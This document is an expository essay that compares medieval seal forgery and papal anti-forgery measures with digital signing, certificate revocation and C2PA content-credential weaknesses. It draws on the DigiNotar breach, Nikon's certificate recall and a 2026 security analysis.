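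Parliament's engraver was able to make a Great Seal while the king had the original, because every impression was a complete pattern, in relief, of the matrix. Each document a chancery issued gave counterfeiters another pattern they could find and copy. The papal chancery used fine detail to make copying harder. By the thirteenth century the bulla had a fixed number of raised dots round its rim and in St Peter's hair and beard, and a careless copyist could easily get the number wrong.

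English law relied on punishment to protect the king's Great Seal. A statute of Edward III made counterfeiting it high treason in 1351. Charles I recalled in a 1643 proclamation that the Lords and Commons had themselves petitioned for this statute, because opinions had differed about what counted as treason. When the Commons replaced the king's image on the seal with a map and a view of their own chamber in 1649, they promptly made counterfeiting the new seal high treason too, punishable by death.

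There is little evidence that the threat deterred forgers. The clearest sign of any effect is that the MPs of 1643 worried about the statute before they copied the seal. They were also unusual forgers, since most still revered the law and had a great deal to lose.

The Catholic Encyclopedia calls the number of spurious papal documents surprisingly great, and the University of Rochester describes the forgery of papal bulls as widespread for much of the Middle Ages. These forgeries cannot show how well the English treason law worked, because popes punished forgers under church law and many of the forgeries did not involve a new matrix. To judge the English law, a historian would need to know how many people counterfeited the Great Seal before and after 1351, but surviving records can show only the cases that somebody detected.

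Detection was uncertain, too. *The Great Seal of James II* points out that few subjects ever saw an impression of the Great Seal, and that few of those who did could have compared it with another. A forger who expected nobody to notice had less reason to fear a death sentence. Vandeput's reported acquittal suggests that even a man widely blamed for stealing the original might escape punishment if the evidence was thin.

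A seal impression gives a counterfeiter a pattern to copy, but the harbour office can publish thousands of digital signatures without revealing anything useful about its secret key, unless the signature method itself has a weakness. To sign in the office's name, a forger has to get access to the key, get the office's own system to use it, or persuade a certificate authority to certify a different key as the office's.

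### Keeping a signing key

Guarding a signing key differs from guarding a matrix mainly because a key can be stolen without going missing. When burglars took Thurlow's matrix, its absence was obvious, and he had a replacement within two days. An intruder who copies a key from an office's computer leaves the original in place and working, so the office may learn of the theft only when a false statement appears. Someone could also misuse a matrix without its going missing, by borrowing it overnight or cutting a new one from an impression, but the borrower had to return it, and the engraver had to do skilled work that might leave visible differences. A copied key is identical to the original, so examining a signature cannot show which copy made it.

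The usual remedy is to make the key hard to copy. A hardware security module is a protected device that generates the key internally and is built never to release it. To sign a video, the press office's software sends a hash to the module and gets a signature back. An intruder who breaks into the office's computers may be able to request signatures while connected, but cannot copy the key. This makes the key more like a matrix, since a thief who wants to keep it has to steal the device.

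The module cannot check whether a statement is genuine before signing it. Nikon's camera signed an outside picture without anyone extracting its key, and an intruder with a clerk's password could similarly get a false statement signed at a ministry. The office therefore has to limit who can request a signature. For an important statement, it can require two officials to approve, much as Parliament required three commissioners. The module can also log every signature automatically, which a matrix could not do for its impressions. The office should keep that log on a separate system and check it against its record of approved statements.

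Separate keys limit the damage further. Suppose the health ministry and the tax office sign with the same key. If someone misuses it to issue a false tax notice, the health ministry's boil-water videos also come under suspicion, and both offices have to stop signing. If each office has its own key, the health ministry can carry on. The English government divided its seals in a similar way, with a Great Seal, a Privy Seal and a signet for the monarch's business and other seals for the courts. Charles I could therefore replace the seal of the Court of Wards without replacing the rest.

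Matrices wore out with use. Queen Victoria went through four Great Seals in 63 years, and Cooper and Jago mention heavy use as one possible reason why the Commonwealth had to remake its seal after only two years. Signing keys don't wear out, so the certificate authority sets an expiry date. If an intruder copies a key ten days into a one-year certificate, the copy could remain useful for almost another year unless somebody notices. If the certificate lasts a week and each renewal uses a new key, the copy is useful for a few days at most. The thief also can't backdate a statement, as the owner of a dead king's matrix could, because an independent timestamp authority supplies the time. Short-lived certificates require reliable automatic renewal, and they are little help against an intruder who is still inside the system when the new key arrives.

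A reader cannot see any of this from the signature. Two manifests may both be valid even if one key was kept in a protected module and the other in an ordinary file on a laptop. C2PA has begun to address the problem with assurance levels, which grade the signing product's security. According to Young and colleagues, the conformance programme has defined and enforced security levels for signing certificates since version 2.3 of the standard, so a validator can tell a well-protected signer from a weaker one.

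A signing key is hardest to protect in a camera. Young and colleagues argue that a conventional camera working offline cannot support high-confidence results, because its owner can tamper with it at leisure. They want manufacturers to build in secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that keep the key apart from the rest of the software. A ministry that signs on its own servers can protect its key more easily, because it can lock the room and monitor the machines.

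The levels are useful only if they are accurate and people can understand them. Young and colleagues urge C2PA to ensure that certificates reflect a product's actual security, and they recommend updating trusted lists when an incident reveals a weakness. In January 2026 they still considered how to display the levels to the public a subject for research. The levels describe only the product that signs the manifest. A ministry that adds an identity assertion has a second key to guard, and a high grade for its editing software does not prove that the ministry guards that key well.

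### DigiNotar

A government can follow all these rules and still suffer if its certificate authority does not. In 2011 this happened to the Dutch state. DigiNotar, a company that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries, issued certificates for websites, for legally binding electronic signatures and for Dutch government services. An intruder got into its network and issued false ones. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, the official investigation by the security firm Fox-IT, reconstructed the events:

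| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder enters DigiNotar's outer web servers |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the network with the certificate servers |
| 10 July | First false certificate |
| 19 July | DigiNotar detects the breach and begins revoking the false certificates it knows of |
| 28 August | Someone publishes a false certificate for google.com that DigiNotar had not revoked |
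| 30 August | DigiNotar calls in Fox-IT |
| 3 September | A director acting for the Dutch state takes operational charge |

At the end of July, DigiNotar believed it had contained the intrusion. In August, however, attackers used the google.com certificate to impersonate Google and intercept people's traffic. The investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. They treated the figure as a very rough guide to the number of people affected, since several users can share an address and one user can have several.

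DigiNotar kept its keys in a hardware security module in a highly secured room, and staff activated them with smartcards. The intruder did not need to remove the keys, because an active key would sign whatever the compromised servers sent to it. Some servers were automatically producing signed lists of revoked certificates, which showed that their keys were active. DigiNotar had no records of when staff had used the smartcards, except that the card for a server handling retail payment certificates had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. That card protected its key better than the others did because, as with the seal under Finch's pillow, nobody could use the key without going through its keeper.

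The investigators found that the intruder had compromised all eight certificate servers. They identified at least 531 false certificates but could not establish the full number, because the logs were on the same servers and the intruder had tampered with them. Suspicious entries might be clues, but the investigators could not rule out false certificates just because the logs had no such entries. They also found unexplained serial numbers on the server that issued government certificates. The software may have been able to produce false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as real ones.

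Nobody could reliably tell the false certificates from the genuine ones, so nobody could safely trust any certificate the affected servers had issued. *DigiNotar* (2013), a journal article on the episode, describes how the Dutch government withdrew its trust from all of the company's certificates. Offices that had done nothing wrong had to replace their certificates while keeping their services running. If an authority on C2PA's Trust List failed in this way, even ministries that had kept their own keys secure could lose their certificates.

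The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* examined how the government had safeguarded its digital communication with citizens. The board criticised both the state and DigiNotar because oversight had relied too much on trust and too little on regular audits. The company soon filed for bankruptcy.

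## Announcing that a seal has been lost or copied

Once somebody else can use a seal, its owner has to warn everyone who might rely on it. The warning must make clear which documents to distrust and arrive before people act on a false one. Medieval and early modern governments sent these warnings by letter and proclamation. Today, a certificate authority records that it has withdrawn a certificate, and the reader's software has to check that record.

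### The pope's circular and other early warnings

In May 1198, four months after his election, Innocent III found that letters were circulating under false bullae. Some bore his name and others that of his predecessor, Celestine III. His officials had caught the forgers in Rome with a stock of sealed letters and were holding them in prison. In *Nicht überall, wo Innozenz draufsteht, ist auch Innozenz drin*, a lecture on forgery at the papal court, Frenz (2008) says the forgers had made a false die. Frenz explains that the start of a reign suited them because the chancery was busy with cases that had piled up while there was no pope, and because few people yet had a specimen of the new pope's seal to compare with a doubtful one.

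On 19 May Innocent ordered the archbishop of Rheims to investigate suspicious letters in his province, and he wrote in the same terms to the other archbishops and their bishops. To deal with the shortage of specimens, he hung one of the forged bullae from the letter next to the genuine one. Comparing the two was to be the first test of a doubtful seal. The forged specimens could have come from the captured letters.

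A bishop had to trust the circular before he could learn anything from it, since a forger could in principle have sent a similar letter with the two seals the other way round. But the popes had been using the same die for the apostles' side of the bulla since the 1180s, so a bishop with older papal letters in his archive could check that side himself.

The circular helped only against that one false die, not against a genuine bulla attached to a false letter. Warnings could also help forgers. Later in 1198 Innocent sent Milan a description of the ways people forged his letters. Frenz cites a thirteenth-century text that applied this description to the charters of German princes and added practical advice for forgers.

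Smaller authorities had to deal with lost seals too. *Proceedings in relation to a Lost Seal. 1431*, a document printed in 1881, comes from Letter Book K, one of the registers in which the City of London recorded its business. A dated register entry recorded a loss, which could matter years later if someone produced a document under the missing seal. But only people who consulted the book or heard about the case would know that the seal was lost.

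The date was essential when the missing seal was a king's. Parliament's ordinance of 1643 counted Charles I's Great Seal as lost from 22 May 1642, so anyone holding a royal grant could check whether it was dated before then. The replacement seal of 1784 had the year on it, so every new impression helped people learn that the old matrix was out of use.

### Withdrawing a certificate

If an intruder copies the harbour office's signing key, the office has to stop using it, because nobody can tell the intruder's signatures from its own. The office gets a certificate for a new key and asks the certificate authority to revoke the old one. Innocent could keep using his own die, because the forged one left visible differences in the lead.

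The authority cannot recall the old certificate, because the office's software has put a copy in every manifest it made, and those files are now on other people's phones and websites. The authority can only record that the certificate is no longer valid and make that record available to validators. They commonly consult it in one of two ways.

A certificate authority can regularly publish a signed file, called a certificate revocation list, with the serial numbers of the certificates it has withdrawn. A validator downloads the whole file and looks up the number it needs. The validator can also make a live query with the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). It sends the authority the number of a single certificate and gets back a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The answer includes the time at which the authority last confirmed that status and usually the time of the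 next update.

The signing software can also make the live query about its own certificate just before it signs, and save the response in the manifest. A reader's validator can then check the saved response without contacting anyone.

C2PA (2026) recommends saved answers in version 2.3 of its specification and forbids signing software from using lists instead, because downloading a complete list for every authority encountered can take a long time and a list could be too large to store in a manifest. If a manifest has no usable saved answer, the validator may make a live query. C2PA made this step optional because a query can reveal to an observer which file somebody is checking.

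The privacy risk is greatest for a certificate that has signed only a few files. If a photographer's camera has its own certificate, someone who watches the queries could work out who is examining that photographer's pictures, which might be dangerous if the pictures show police violence. A ministry may have signed hundreds of statements with its certificate, so a query about it reveals only that somebody has opened one of them.

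Under C2PA's definition, a revoked certificate makes a manifest invalid only if the validator detects the revocation. A validator may skip the live query, in which case it records the code "skipped". C2PA classes this code as information, not as a failure, so the manifest can still be valid. Unless the tool displays the code, the reader cannot tell whether the certificate passed the check or the validator skipped it.

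C2PA has a more reliable way to deal with a certificate authority that fails altogether, as DigiNotar did. The authority's entry on a trust list can have an end date, and validators must not rely on the entry for signatures made after that date. This check requires no live query. But an end date also affects every honest customer of that authority, so it is a poor remedy for one stolen key.

### Four statements under one certificate

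Suppose the intruder copies the harbour office's key on 4 March. The office finds out on 9 March, and the authority revokes the certificate the same day. On 13 March a reader opens four statements signed with the key. All four have trusted timestamps. The first three also have saved answers from the authority, which reported the certificate as good until 9 March.

| Signed | Text | Who signed it | Validator ignores revocation | Validator checks revocation |
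|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | "The port is open" | The office | Valid | Valid |
| 5 March | "The port is shut" | The intruder | Valid | Valid |
| 7 March | "The port is open" | The office | Valid | Valid |
| 12 March | "The port is shut" | The intruder | Valid | Revoked |

In the last column, the validator accepts a saved answer if it finds one and otherwise makes a live query. This changes the result only for the statement of 12 March. The benefit is still large, because without the check the intruder could keep issuing statements in the office's name until the certificate expired. C2PA advises tools not to display information from a manifest that has failed validation. If they display it anyway, they must warn the reader not to attribute it to the signer.

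Neither validator can distinguish the false statement of 5 March from the genuine one of 7 March, because the same key signed both while the certificate was valid. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the two manifests, such as the office's own record of what it approved. The office therefore has to publish its own notice listing the genuine statements from those five days. In 1643 Parliament avoided this work by annulling whole classes of documents from the date of the loss. This harmed people who had obtained their grants in good faith.

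The saved answers also protect the office's older statements. If its software had not saved an answer on 1 March, the validator would have had to query the authority live about that day's statement too, and the authority would have answered "revoked". Version 2.3 accepts a statement despite that answer if its timestamp is earlier than the revocation and falls within the period that the answer covers. But this period normally starts when the authority last confirmed the certificate's status, so for a "revoked" answer it would hardly ever include any time before the revocation. A validator that followed the rule literally would therefore reject the genuine statement of 1 March along with the forgery of 12 March.

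An office could also protect statements it has already published by adding a saved answer to the manifest later. But it would have to do so before anything went wrong, because from 9 March the authority would no longer answer "good".

### The Nikon certificates

In September 2025 Nikon had to withdraw certificates on a large scale after the photographer Adam Horshack got its Z6 III camera to sign pictures it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service, but the suspension only stopped more cameras from receiving certificates. Owners who already had one could keep signing pictures as long as they did not connect the camera to Nikon's cloud service, which would have deleted the certificate.

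Later that month, Nikon emailed users a notice invalidating every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reports that users could no longer treat the credentials on their images as proof of provenance. This applied to honest photographs as well as to Horshack's tests. Nikon had chosen the same blunt solution as Parliament, which was reasonable because the signatures gave no way to tell the two kinds of picture apart.

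Nikon could email the camera owners, but the people who most needed the warning were those who might later see one of the pictures, such as editors and readers. Nikon had no way to write to them, so it relied on validators to pass on the warning.

The validators did not check for revocation. Horshack told PetaPixel that C2PA's software included the code for this check but that the available tools left it off by default. When someone switched it on, his images failed, as they should have. He asked the developers of c2patool, a program for checking Content Credentials, to turn the check on by default. He thought Nikon had done everything it could.

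Besides revoking certificates, Nikon switched off its own online verification for all its cameras, not just the Z6 III, according to heise online's *Photo news*. Meanwhile, other checking sites continued to accept the false pictures. heise online thought that few fakes had probably got into circulation, because hardly anyone was using the technology yet, but doubted that C2PA had planned for a global recall of certificates.

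### The 2026 security analysis

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is a security analysis of C2PA, first released on 23 April. It found that Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature on an AI-made image from Horshack's camera as valid more than six months after Nikon revoked the certificate. Another validator, Verifieddit, reported the same signature as invalid. Neither tool mentioned the revocation, so Verifieddit's users got the right result but weren't told the reason.

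The analysis dates the revocation to November 2025, but PetaPixel had already reported in September that the images failed when the check was on. The earlier date fits better with a gap of more than six months. On either date, Adobe had months to act. When the British government announced its trial of Content Credentials in October 2026, it named Inspect as a tool that readers could use. If Adobe has not changed Inspect since the analysis, the tool could show readers a valid result for a statement signed with a stolen key, even after the authority had revoked the certificate.

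Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, a selection of validators and an early version of the conformance programme. Nine of the eleven authors work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. The other two are Edward Zieglar of the National Security Agency, which had recommended Content Credentials in its January 2025 guidance, and Neal Krawetz, who runs the computer forensics company Hacker Factor and has been evaluating C2PA since 2021.

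They also carried out the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In such an analysis, researchers write a precise model of the exchange between the participants and add an attacker who can intercept, alter and replay messages but cannot break the cryptography. The team used the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, a program that starts from an assumption, such as that a validator has accepted a manifest, and finds every essentially different sequence of events that could have led to it. If the signer and the validator have different values for the same item in any of these sequences, the protocol does not guarantee that they agree on it.

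Golaszewski and Krawetz (2026) reported in a February talk that, in the model, the signer and validator agree on the assertions in the claim but may disagree about its trusted timestamp. They therefore concluded that C2PA achieves its limited goal of making tampering with the assertions detectable.

Golaszewski and colleagues were much harsher in April, concluding that C2PA achieves none of its claimed security goals. The two goals they count are that validators should detect tampering with the credential and changes to the parts of the file it protects. They add three goals that they consider essential and find that C2PA misses these as well. They call C2PA a promising idea that nobody should yet rely on for high-stakes uses such as journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They also criticise replaceable timestamps, unprotected parts of files, validators that disagree, credentials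 that expire and a conformance programme that certifies products without technical review.

The revocation finding explains much of the change in tone. According to the analysis, many conforming validators fail to check revocation properly, and some accept credentials known to be compromised. A person with a stolen key can alter a picture, sign it again and have it accepted. A guarantee that validators will detect tampering then fails, even though the signature method is sound. The analysis concludes that missing revocation checks alone defeat all five goals.

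This conclusion is among the best supported in the analysis because it does not depend on the formal model. Anyone can confirm from the specification that the live query is optional, and the Nikon image shows what happens when a tool leaves it out. The problem is narrower than the overall verdict suggests, since it affects only certificates whose keys have been stolen or misused. If the harbour office has kept its key safe, its signatures are as hard to forge as before, but a reader cannot know whether the key is safe without checking revocation.

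The paper also disputes C2PA's privacy argument, pointing out that lists protect privacy much better than live queries do. A validator that downloads a whole list does not disclose which certificate it is checking. C2PA's objection that lists are large and slow to download is strongest when software has to fetch one while checking a file, or store one in a manifest. It is weaker when a validator, which already keeps a list of trusted authorities, downloads their revocation lists regularly in the background. Privacy is a good reason to avoid live queries for some files, but it does not justify skipping revocation checks altogether.

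C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3, dated January 2026, and Google adopted some in its Pixel 10 Pro phone. Signing software can now declare which version of the specification it followed; the team had criticised the absence of this information. C2PA also clarified how validators should handle OCSP answers but left the live query optional. The team says that version 2.4, which followed in April, addressed none of its remaining concerns.

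### Speed, reach and the duty to know

A certificate authority can change a certificate's status from "good" to "revoked" almost as soon as it decides to. Innocent's letters took weeks to reach distant bishops, and Parliament published its ordinance nearly eighteen months after the date it gave for the loss of the Great Seal. But much of the delay in a modern case comes before the announcement, because an intrusion can go unnoticed for much longer than a missing matrix; DigiNotar took a month to detect its intruder.

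Innocent's warning went only to archbishops and bishops, so a parish priest or a landholder with a doubtful letter had to hope that his bishop would examine it. In principle, anyone with an internet connection can now check with an authority whether a certificate has been revoked, and that is far more people than any medieval chancery could address. But the bishops received the pope's warning without asking for it, even if they had never suspected a letter. A revocation reaches only people whose software checks for it, and a reader who sees "valid" on the screen has no reason to look further.

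The older announcements also made clear who had to act. Innocent ordered his bishops to investigate, and in 1643 Parliament and the king each threatened anyone who relied on the other's seal. A sheriff caught between them knew that he had to choose. C2PA's specification requires a validator to try to find out whether a certificate has been revoked, but allows it to skip the live query. In practice, the developers who choose a tool's default settings decide whether it makes that query. They do not issue the statement, and they may never hear from the people who relied on it.

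A ministry whose key has been copied needs to tell broadcasters, newspapers and other public offices directly which certificate to reject and from what date, rather than leave the announcement to its certificate authority. The notice also needs to list the genuine statements the ministry issued in the doubtful period, and it has to be signed with a different key.

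## Binding the seal to one text

A matrix makes the same impression whatever the document says, so its seals can be misused even if nobody steals or copies it. The lead seal on a papal letter granting someone a church income had the same design as the one on a letter refusing it. A forger with one genuine letter could therefore move its seal to a false letter, or leave the seal in place and change the words. Only a cord or a strip of parchment connected the seal to the text, so anyone who suspected a forgery had to examine that connection as well as the seal.

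### The Milan canonry

In 1198 Johannes de Ciliano showed the cathedral chapter of Milan a letter in which Pope Innocent III ordered the chapter to make him a canon, with a share of its income. Frenz explains that the canons were indignant because Innocent had exempted them from such orders only a few weeks earlier. Each extra canon also reduced the others' share. The canons sent the letter to Rome to find out whether Innocent had really issued it.

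Innocent replied on 4 September. He was sure he had not approved the letter, and its wording and handwriting seemed slightly wrong, but to his astonishment the bulla was genuine. He examined the lead from all sides and noticed a slight swelling at the top, where the cord went in. When he pulled gently on the cord there, the cut end came out and the rest stayed in the lead. Somebody had taken the bulla from another letter and fastened it to this one. Innocent sent the letter back to Milan so that the canons could see the evidence.

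The canons had doubted the letter because it contradicted one they already had, and Innocent doubted it because he did not remember approving it. Most people who received a false letter had neither advantage. Frenz thinks the case might have ended differently if Johannes had paid a bit more to bribe a real chancery scribe to write the letter.

Seven years later, the monks of Evesham Abbey, in a dispute with the bishop of Worcester, showed Innocent two privileges of Pope Constantine dated 709 and 710. Poole takes the story from Thomas of Marlborough, the monk who argued the abbey's case. Innocent pulled at the seal and the parchment to see whether they would separate, passed the documents round his cardinals and declared that such privileges could not be forged. Both were forgeries, which Poole dates to the tenth century. They were written on parchment, whereas a papal letter of Constantine's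 time would have been on papyrus. A firm cord was good evidence that nobody had moved the seal, but a forger could have made the seal and the letter together.

### Innocent's list of forgeries

In his reply to Milan, Innocent also described the kinds of forgery he knew about, so that the canons could recognise them. Frenz suspects that a convicted forger had told him about them in return for mercy.

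The list begins with a false bulla, which a reader could detect by comparing it with a genuine one. Three more entries put a genuine bulla on a false letter, and they differ only in what the forger did to the cord:

- He replaced the whole cord. The lead might then be uneven, or its design blurred, where he had disturbed it.
- He cut the cord where a fold in the parchment hid it and mended it with a similar piece. A reader who looked under the fold could find the join.
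- He cut the cord at the lead and pushed it back in, as in Milan. The lead might be swollen there and the cord loose.

The fifth kind is a small erasure in a genuine letter, and its sign is a scraped patch on the parchment.

The letter later became part of the Decretals, the collection of papal law that Gregory IX issued in 1234, where the list has two more entries. In the first, the forger removed all the writing from a genuine sealed letter and wrote a new text on the same parchment. A thirteenth-century German version of the list advised holding a suspect document up to the sun, because some of the old writing always remained. In the second, the forger removed the text and glued a very thin sheet with new writing over the blank space. The edge of the extra sheet presumably revealed the forgery.

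Frenz credits Innocent with the glued sheet. But Poole found neither addition in the pope's own register or in an early collection of his rulings, so a later editor probably added both. Innocent had also warned of letters obtained through unauthorised routes and of false letters slipped into a batch for sealing. These bring the total to nine, the number of kinds that the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Forgery, Forger* finds in the letter.

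The same article quotes a Latin verse that reminded judges to examine a document's form, style, cord, parchment, erasures and seal. Only two of the six concern the seal or its attachment, which seems to reflect how little a genuine seal could prove by itself.

### Changing the words under a genuine seal

A forger could alter a genuine letter without touching the seal. *Lexikon der Papstdiplomatik* (Frenz 2019), a reference work on papal documents, lists several people caught doing this. In 1455 Petrus Bach, a priest from Liège, confessed to scraping out parts of a name in a papal letter and writing other characters in their place.

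Scraped parchment did not prove a forgery, because scribes also scraped out their own mistakes. About six weeks after his reply to Milan, Innocent examined a disputed order, found only that somebody had erased a few letters, and accepted it as genuine. Alexander III, an earlier pope, had ruled that scribes could correct errors in the part of a letter that set out the facts. In 1321 a cleric, Thomas Normannus, obtained a pardon for changing words in his own letter and adding letters and dots that the scribe had left out. The seal could not show whether a change was a correction or a fraud, so a judge had to decide.

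The most notorious case, which the papal master of ceremonies Johannes Burchard described in his diary, came to light in 1489. Domenico Gentile, a scribe in the papal chancery, worked with Francesco Maldente, a canon of Forlì, who found the customers and agreed a price. They obtained a genuine letter on some routine matter, and Gentile replaced its text with the one the customer wanted. He confessed to about fifty forgeries, including one that allowed a married priest from the diocese of Rouen to keep his wife. Customers paid from 100 to 2,000 ducats, when a grant of a church income normally cost about ten. The authorities executed both men that October.

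By then several offices checked each papal letter, and a single letter could easily bear twenty officials' signatures. Gentile left their marks in place, so his forgeries had the genuine lead seal on its original cord, a real scribe's handwriting and a full set of approvals, but the officials had approved a different text. Nobody recorded how the forgery ring was discovered.

### A signature that fits one text

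Neither the Milan method nor Gentile's works against a digital signature. The harbour office's signature on "The port is open" fails if somebody moves it to a file that reads "The port is shut", or changes the sentence in the original file. In its list of threats, C2PA accepts that people can copy a credential from one file to another but expects validators to detect the copying.

C2PA's specification also permits soft bindings, which are much looser than the hard binding. A soft binding can be an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, a value calculated from features that a picture shares with its near-duplicates. It helps a tool find the credential of a file that has lost it. But C2PA warns that somebody could craft a false picture to match a genuine one's soft binding, and a tool might then attach the genuine credential to the false picture. Such a forgery is the closest digital equivalent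 of the Milan letter. According to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), version 2.4 of the specification forbids using a soft binding as a hard binding.

A correction breaks a hard binding just as a fraud does. Thomas Normannus's missing dots would have broken a signature, and so would Petrus Bach's altered name. Publishers sometimes have good reasons to change a file after signing it, for example to delete a location that could put someone in danger. One solution in the specification is an update manifest, a new signed layer that adds or removes information while the picture stays the same. The new layer has to refer to the manifest it updates, so a reader can see that something changed. The specification also lets signing software leave part of a file out of the hard binding, and nobody can then detect a change to that part.

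### Parts of a file that the signature does not cover

The file's hash cannot cover the manifest, because writing the manifest into the file would then make the hash wrong. The signing software therefore has to skip the manifest, which the signature protects separately. The software can also skip other parts of the file, and C2PA calls each skipped part an exclusion range.

The harbour office's arithmetic shows the effect. If its software leaves the last word out of the checksum, it adds up only "The port is". The total is 681, so the checksum is 81:

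- signing: 81¹⁵ mod 115 = 36
- checking: 36³ mod 115 = 81

The signature 36 is now correct for both "The port is open" and "The port is shut", because the calculation leaves out the only word that differs.

Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone excludes a photograph's location from the data that its content credential protects. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a picture from one of these phones and opened it in Proofmode Verify, a validator that conforms to C2PA's programme. The validator displayed the false location and did not detect the change.

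The exclusion is for privacy, since someone who photographs their own home may later want to remove the location without invalidating the credential. But if the signature doesn't cover the location, replacing it with another also leaves the credential valid. Golaszewski and colleagues want the signature to cover the whole file, including ordinary metadata, and propose additional signatures to handle later deletions.

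C2PA already allows signed information to be deleted. A signer can put the location in an assertion, and if somebody later removes that assertion, the new claim must declare the removal. According to C2PA, users have been able to see more detail about redactions since version 2.3. The hash of the deleted location stays in the manifest, so someone might work out the location by testing likely places against it. C2PA therefore requires each assertion to include a long random value, which makes such guessing impractical.

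Privacy alone therefore does not require leaving the location unprotected. The exclusion's practical advantage is that an ordinary photo app without C2PA support can delete the location. That may be reason enough for family photographs, but it is a poor reason for a defence ministry's picture of an air strike, where the location may be the fact in dispute. A ministry should find out what its software excludes and put any location that matters in an assertion.

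Validators could also reduce the harm if they marked the location as unprotected or left it out. The specification calls a file valid if the parts covered by its bindings are unchanged, so Proofmode Verify followed the specification when it accepted the picture. Google (2025) says that it wants to separate media with verifiable proof of how it was made from media without such proof. The altered picture still has that proof, but a reader who sees a location next to a valid credential will probably assume that the signature covers both.

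A papal official exploited a similar gap in the mid-seventeenth century. Francesco Canonici, known as Mascabruno, handled petitions that the pope approved by signing them. If a petition asked for something the pope would have refused, Mascabruno wrote a harmless summary at the foot of the page, and the pope relied on it when he signed. Mascabruno then replaced the summary with an accurate one. The pope's signature was genuine and unaltered, but it did not prevent changes to the margin. Mascabruno's sudden wealth and a complaint from the Portuguese ambassador exposed him, and he was beheaded in 1652.

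### Timestamps that somebody can replace

The signature also does not cover a trusted timestamp, because the timestamp authority stamps the finished signature. Golaszewski and colleagues found that nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. Someone can therefore replace it without invalidating the signature. When the researchers altered the timestamp of a test image, validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

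C2PA's own list of threats includes replacing a signed statement's timestamp. Suppose the harbour office signs "The port is open" at noon, and two hours later a ship sinks in the harbour entrance. If somebody replaces the noon timestamp with one from three o'clock, the office seems to have declared the port open after the accident. The words and the signature are both genuine. An honest timestamp authority gives only the current time, so a replacement can make a statement look newer than it is but not older.

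C2PA suggests making another signature that covers both the content and the original timestamp, or uploading a copy to a public place that records the date. Golaszewski and colleagues propose recording the time in a timestamped assertion, which the signature would cover. If somebody replaced the outer timestamp, it would no longer match the time in the assertion.

The specification also has an optional field in which signing software can record a "claimed time of signing". The signature covers this field, so someone who trusts the harbour office can use it to check whether an outsider has changed the date. It cannot show whether the office lied about when it made the statement, because the time comes from the signer. A simpler precaution is to put the date and time in the statement itself, as chanceries did. The hard binding covers those words, so a replaced timestamp would contradict them.

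### Signing again under another name

C2PA does not prevent anyone from removing a file's entire credential and then using suitable software to sign the file again. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) lists this among the known weaknesses of C2PA and calls it re-signing. The new manifest can contain different statements about the file, and its signature is valid because the new signer used a real certificate and did not impersonate the original signer.

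The medieval equivalent of re-signing a file would be to cut the pope's bulla off a letter and attach one's own seal. Anyone who looked at the wax would have seen the wrong name, but on a screen the original file and the re-signed one may both appear as "valid".

Someone could, for example, take the health ministry's boil-water video, remove its credential, cut out the list of affected districts and sign the result with an ordinary editing program. A validator would report the new credential as valid and perhaps as trusted. A reader would have to check the signer's name and the recorded history to notice the substitution. The ministry's verified name would be missing, and the history would begin with the shortened video, with no earlier manifest from the ministry.

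The reader needs to check both, because an honest broadcaster might also shorten the video and sign its own version. Its software would keep the ministry's manifest as an "ingredient", C2PA's word for a source file, and record the edit, so the reader could follow the history back to the ministry. But a dishonest editor could keep the ministry's manifest too, so the ministry's name in the history shows only that its video was a source. The reader has to look for the ministry's name in the newest manifest to find out whether it issued the present version.

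The newest manifest contains a hash of the ingredient's manifest, so a validator can detect an altered or substituted one. Someone who wants to hide the ministry's version therefore has to discard the whole history and start again.

A missing history is only weak evidence of deception. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that people sometimes edit a file without updating its provenance, and says that readers can still trust the file based on who signed its newest credential. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) says that verification cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. Someone who has only the shortened video cannot tell from the credential that a longer one existed. The missing name is a useful warning only if people know that the ministry always signs its videos, so the ministry should publish the exact name it uses and sign consistently.

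### Innocent's list and its modern counterparts

Innocent's list does not include re-signing, since a forger had little to gain from putting his own seal on a pope's letter. Most of the methods he does list fail against a hard binding. The table marks these "none", although a tool that relied only on a soft binding could still match a genuine credential to a false file.

| Kind of forgery | Where it appears | Nearest modern counterpart |
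|---|---|---|
| False bulla | Innocent's five | A false certificate in an institution's name, like those the intruder made at DigiNotar |
| Genuine bulla moved on a new cord | Innocent's five | None |
| Genuine bulla moved, cord mended under the fold | Innocent's five | None |
| Genuine bulla moved, cord pushed back into the lead | Innocent's five | None |
| Small erasure in a genuine letter | Innocent's five | A changed location in an excluded part of the file, or a replaced timestamp |
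| Text removed and rewritten | Added in the Decretals | None |
| New text glued over the old | Added in the Decretals | None |
| Letter obtained through an unauthorised route | Innocent's further warnings | None, because a validator can check a file however it arrived |
| False letter slipped in for sealing | Innocent's further warnings | An outside picture signed by Nikon's camera |

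## Delivering a statement with its credential still attached

A hard binding stops a forger from moving a ministry's credential to another file, but it does not keep the credential on the ministry's own file. Anyone can remove the whole manifest, and the picture or video will still open normally. C2PA concedes in its security document that the standard does not protect against complete removal. Many removals are accidents, because ordinary publishing software drops or breaks the manifest.

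A wax seal that fell off a deed usually left slits or a torn tag in the parchment, but a file stripped of its credential looks the same as one that never had one.

### Where the credential comes off

Suppose the health ministry signs its boil-water video and posts it on its website. A resident who downloads the file also gets the manifest, but most residents will probably see the video elsewhere.

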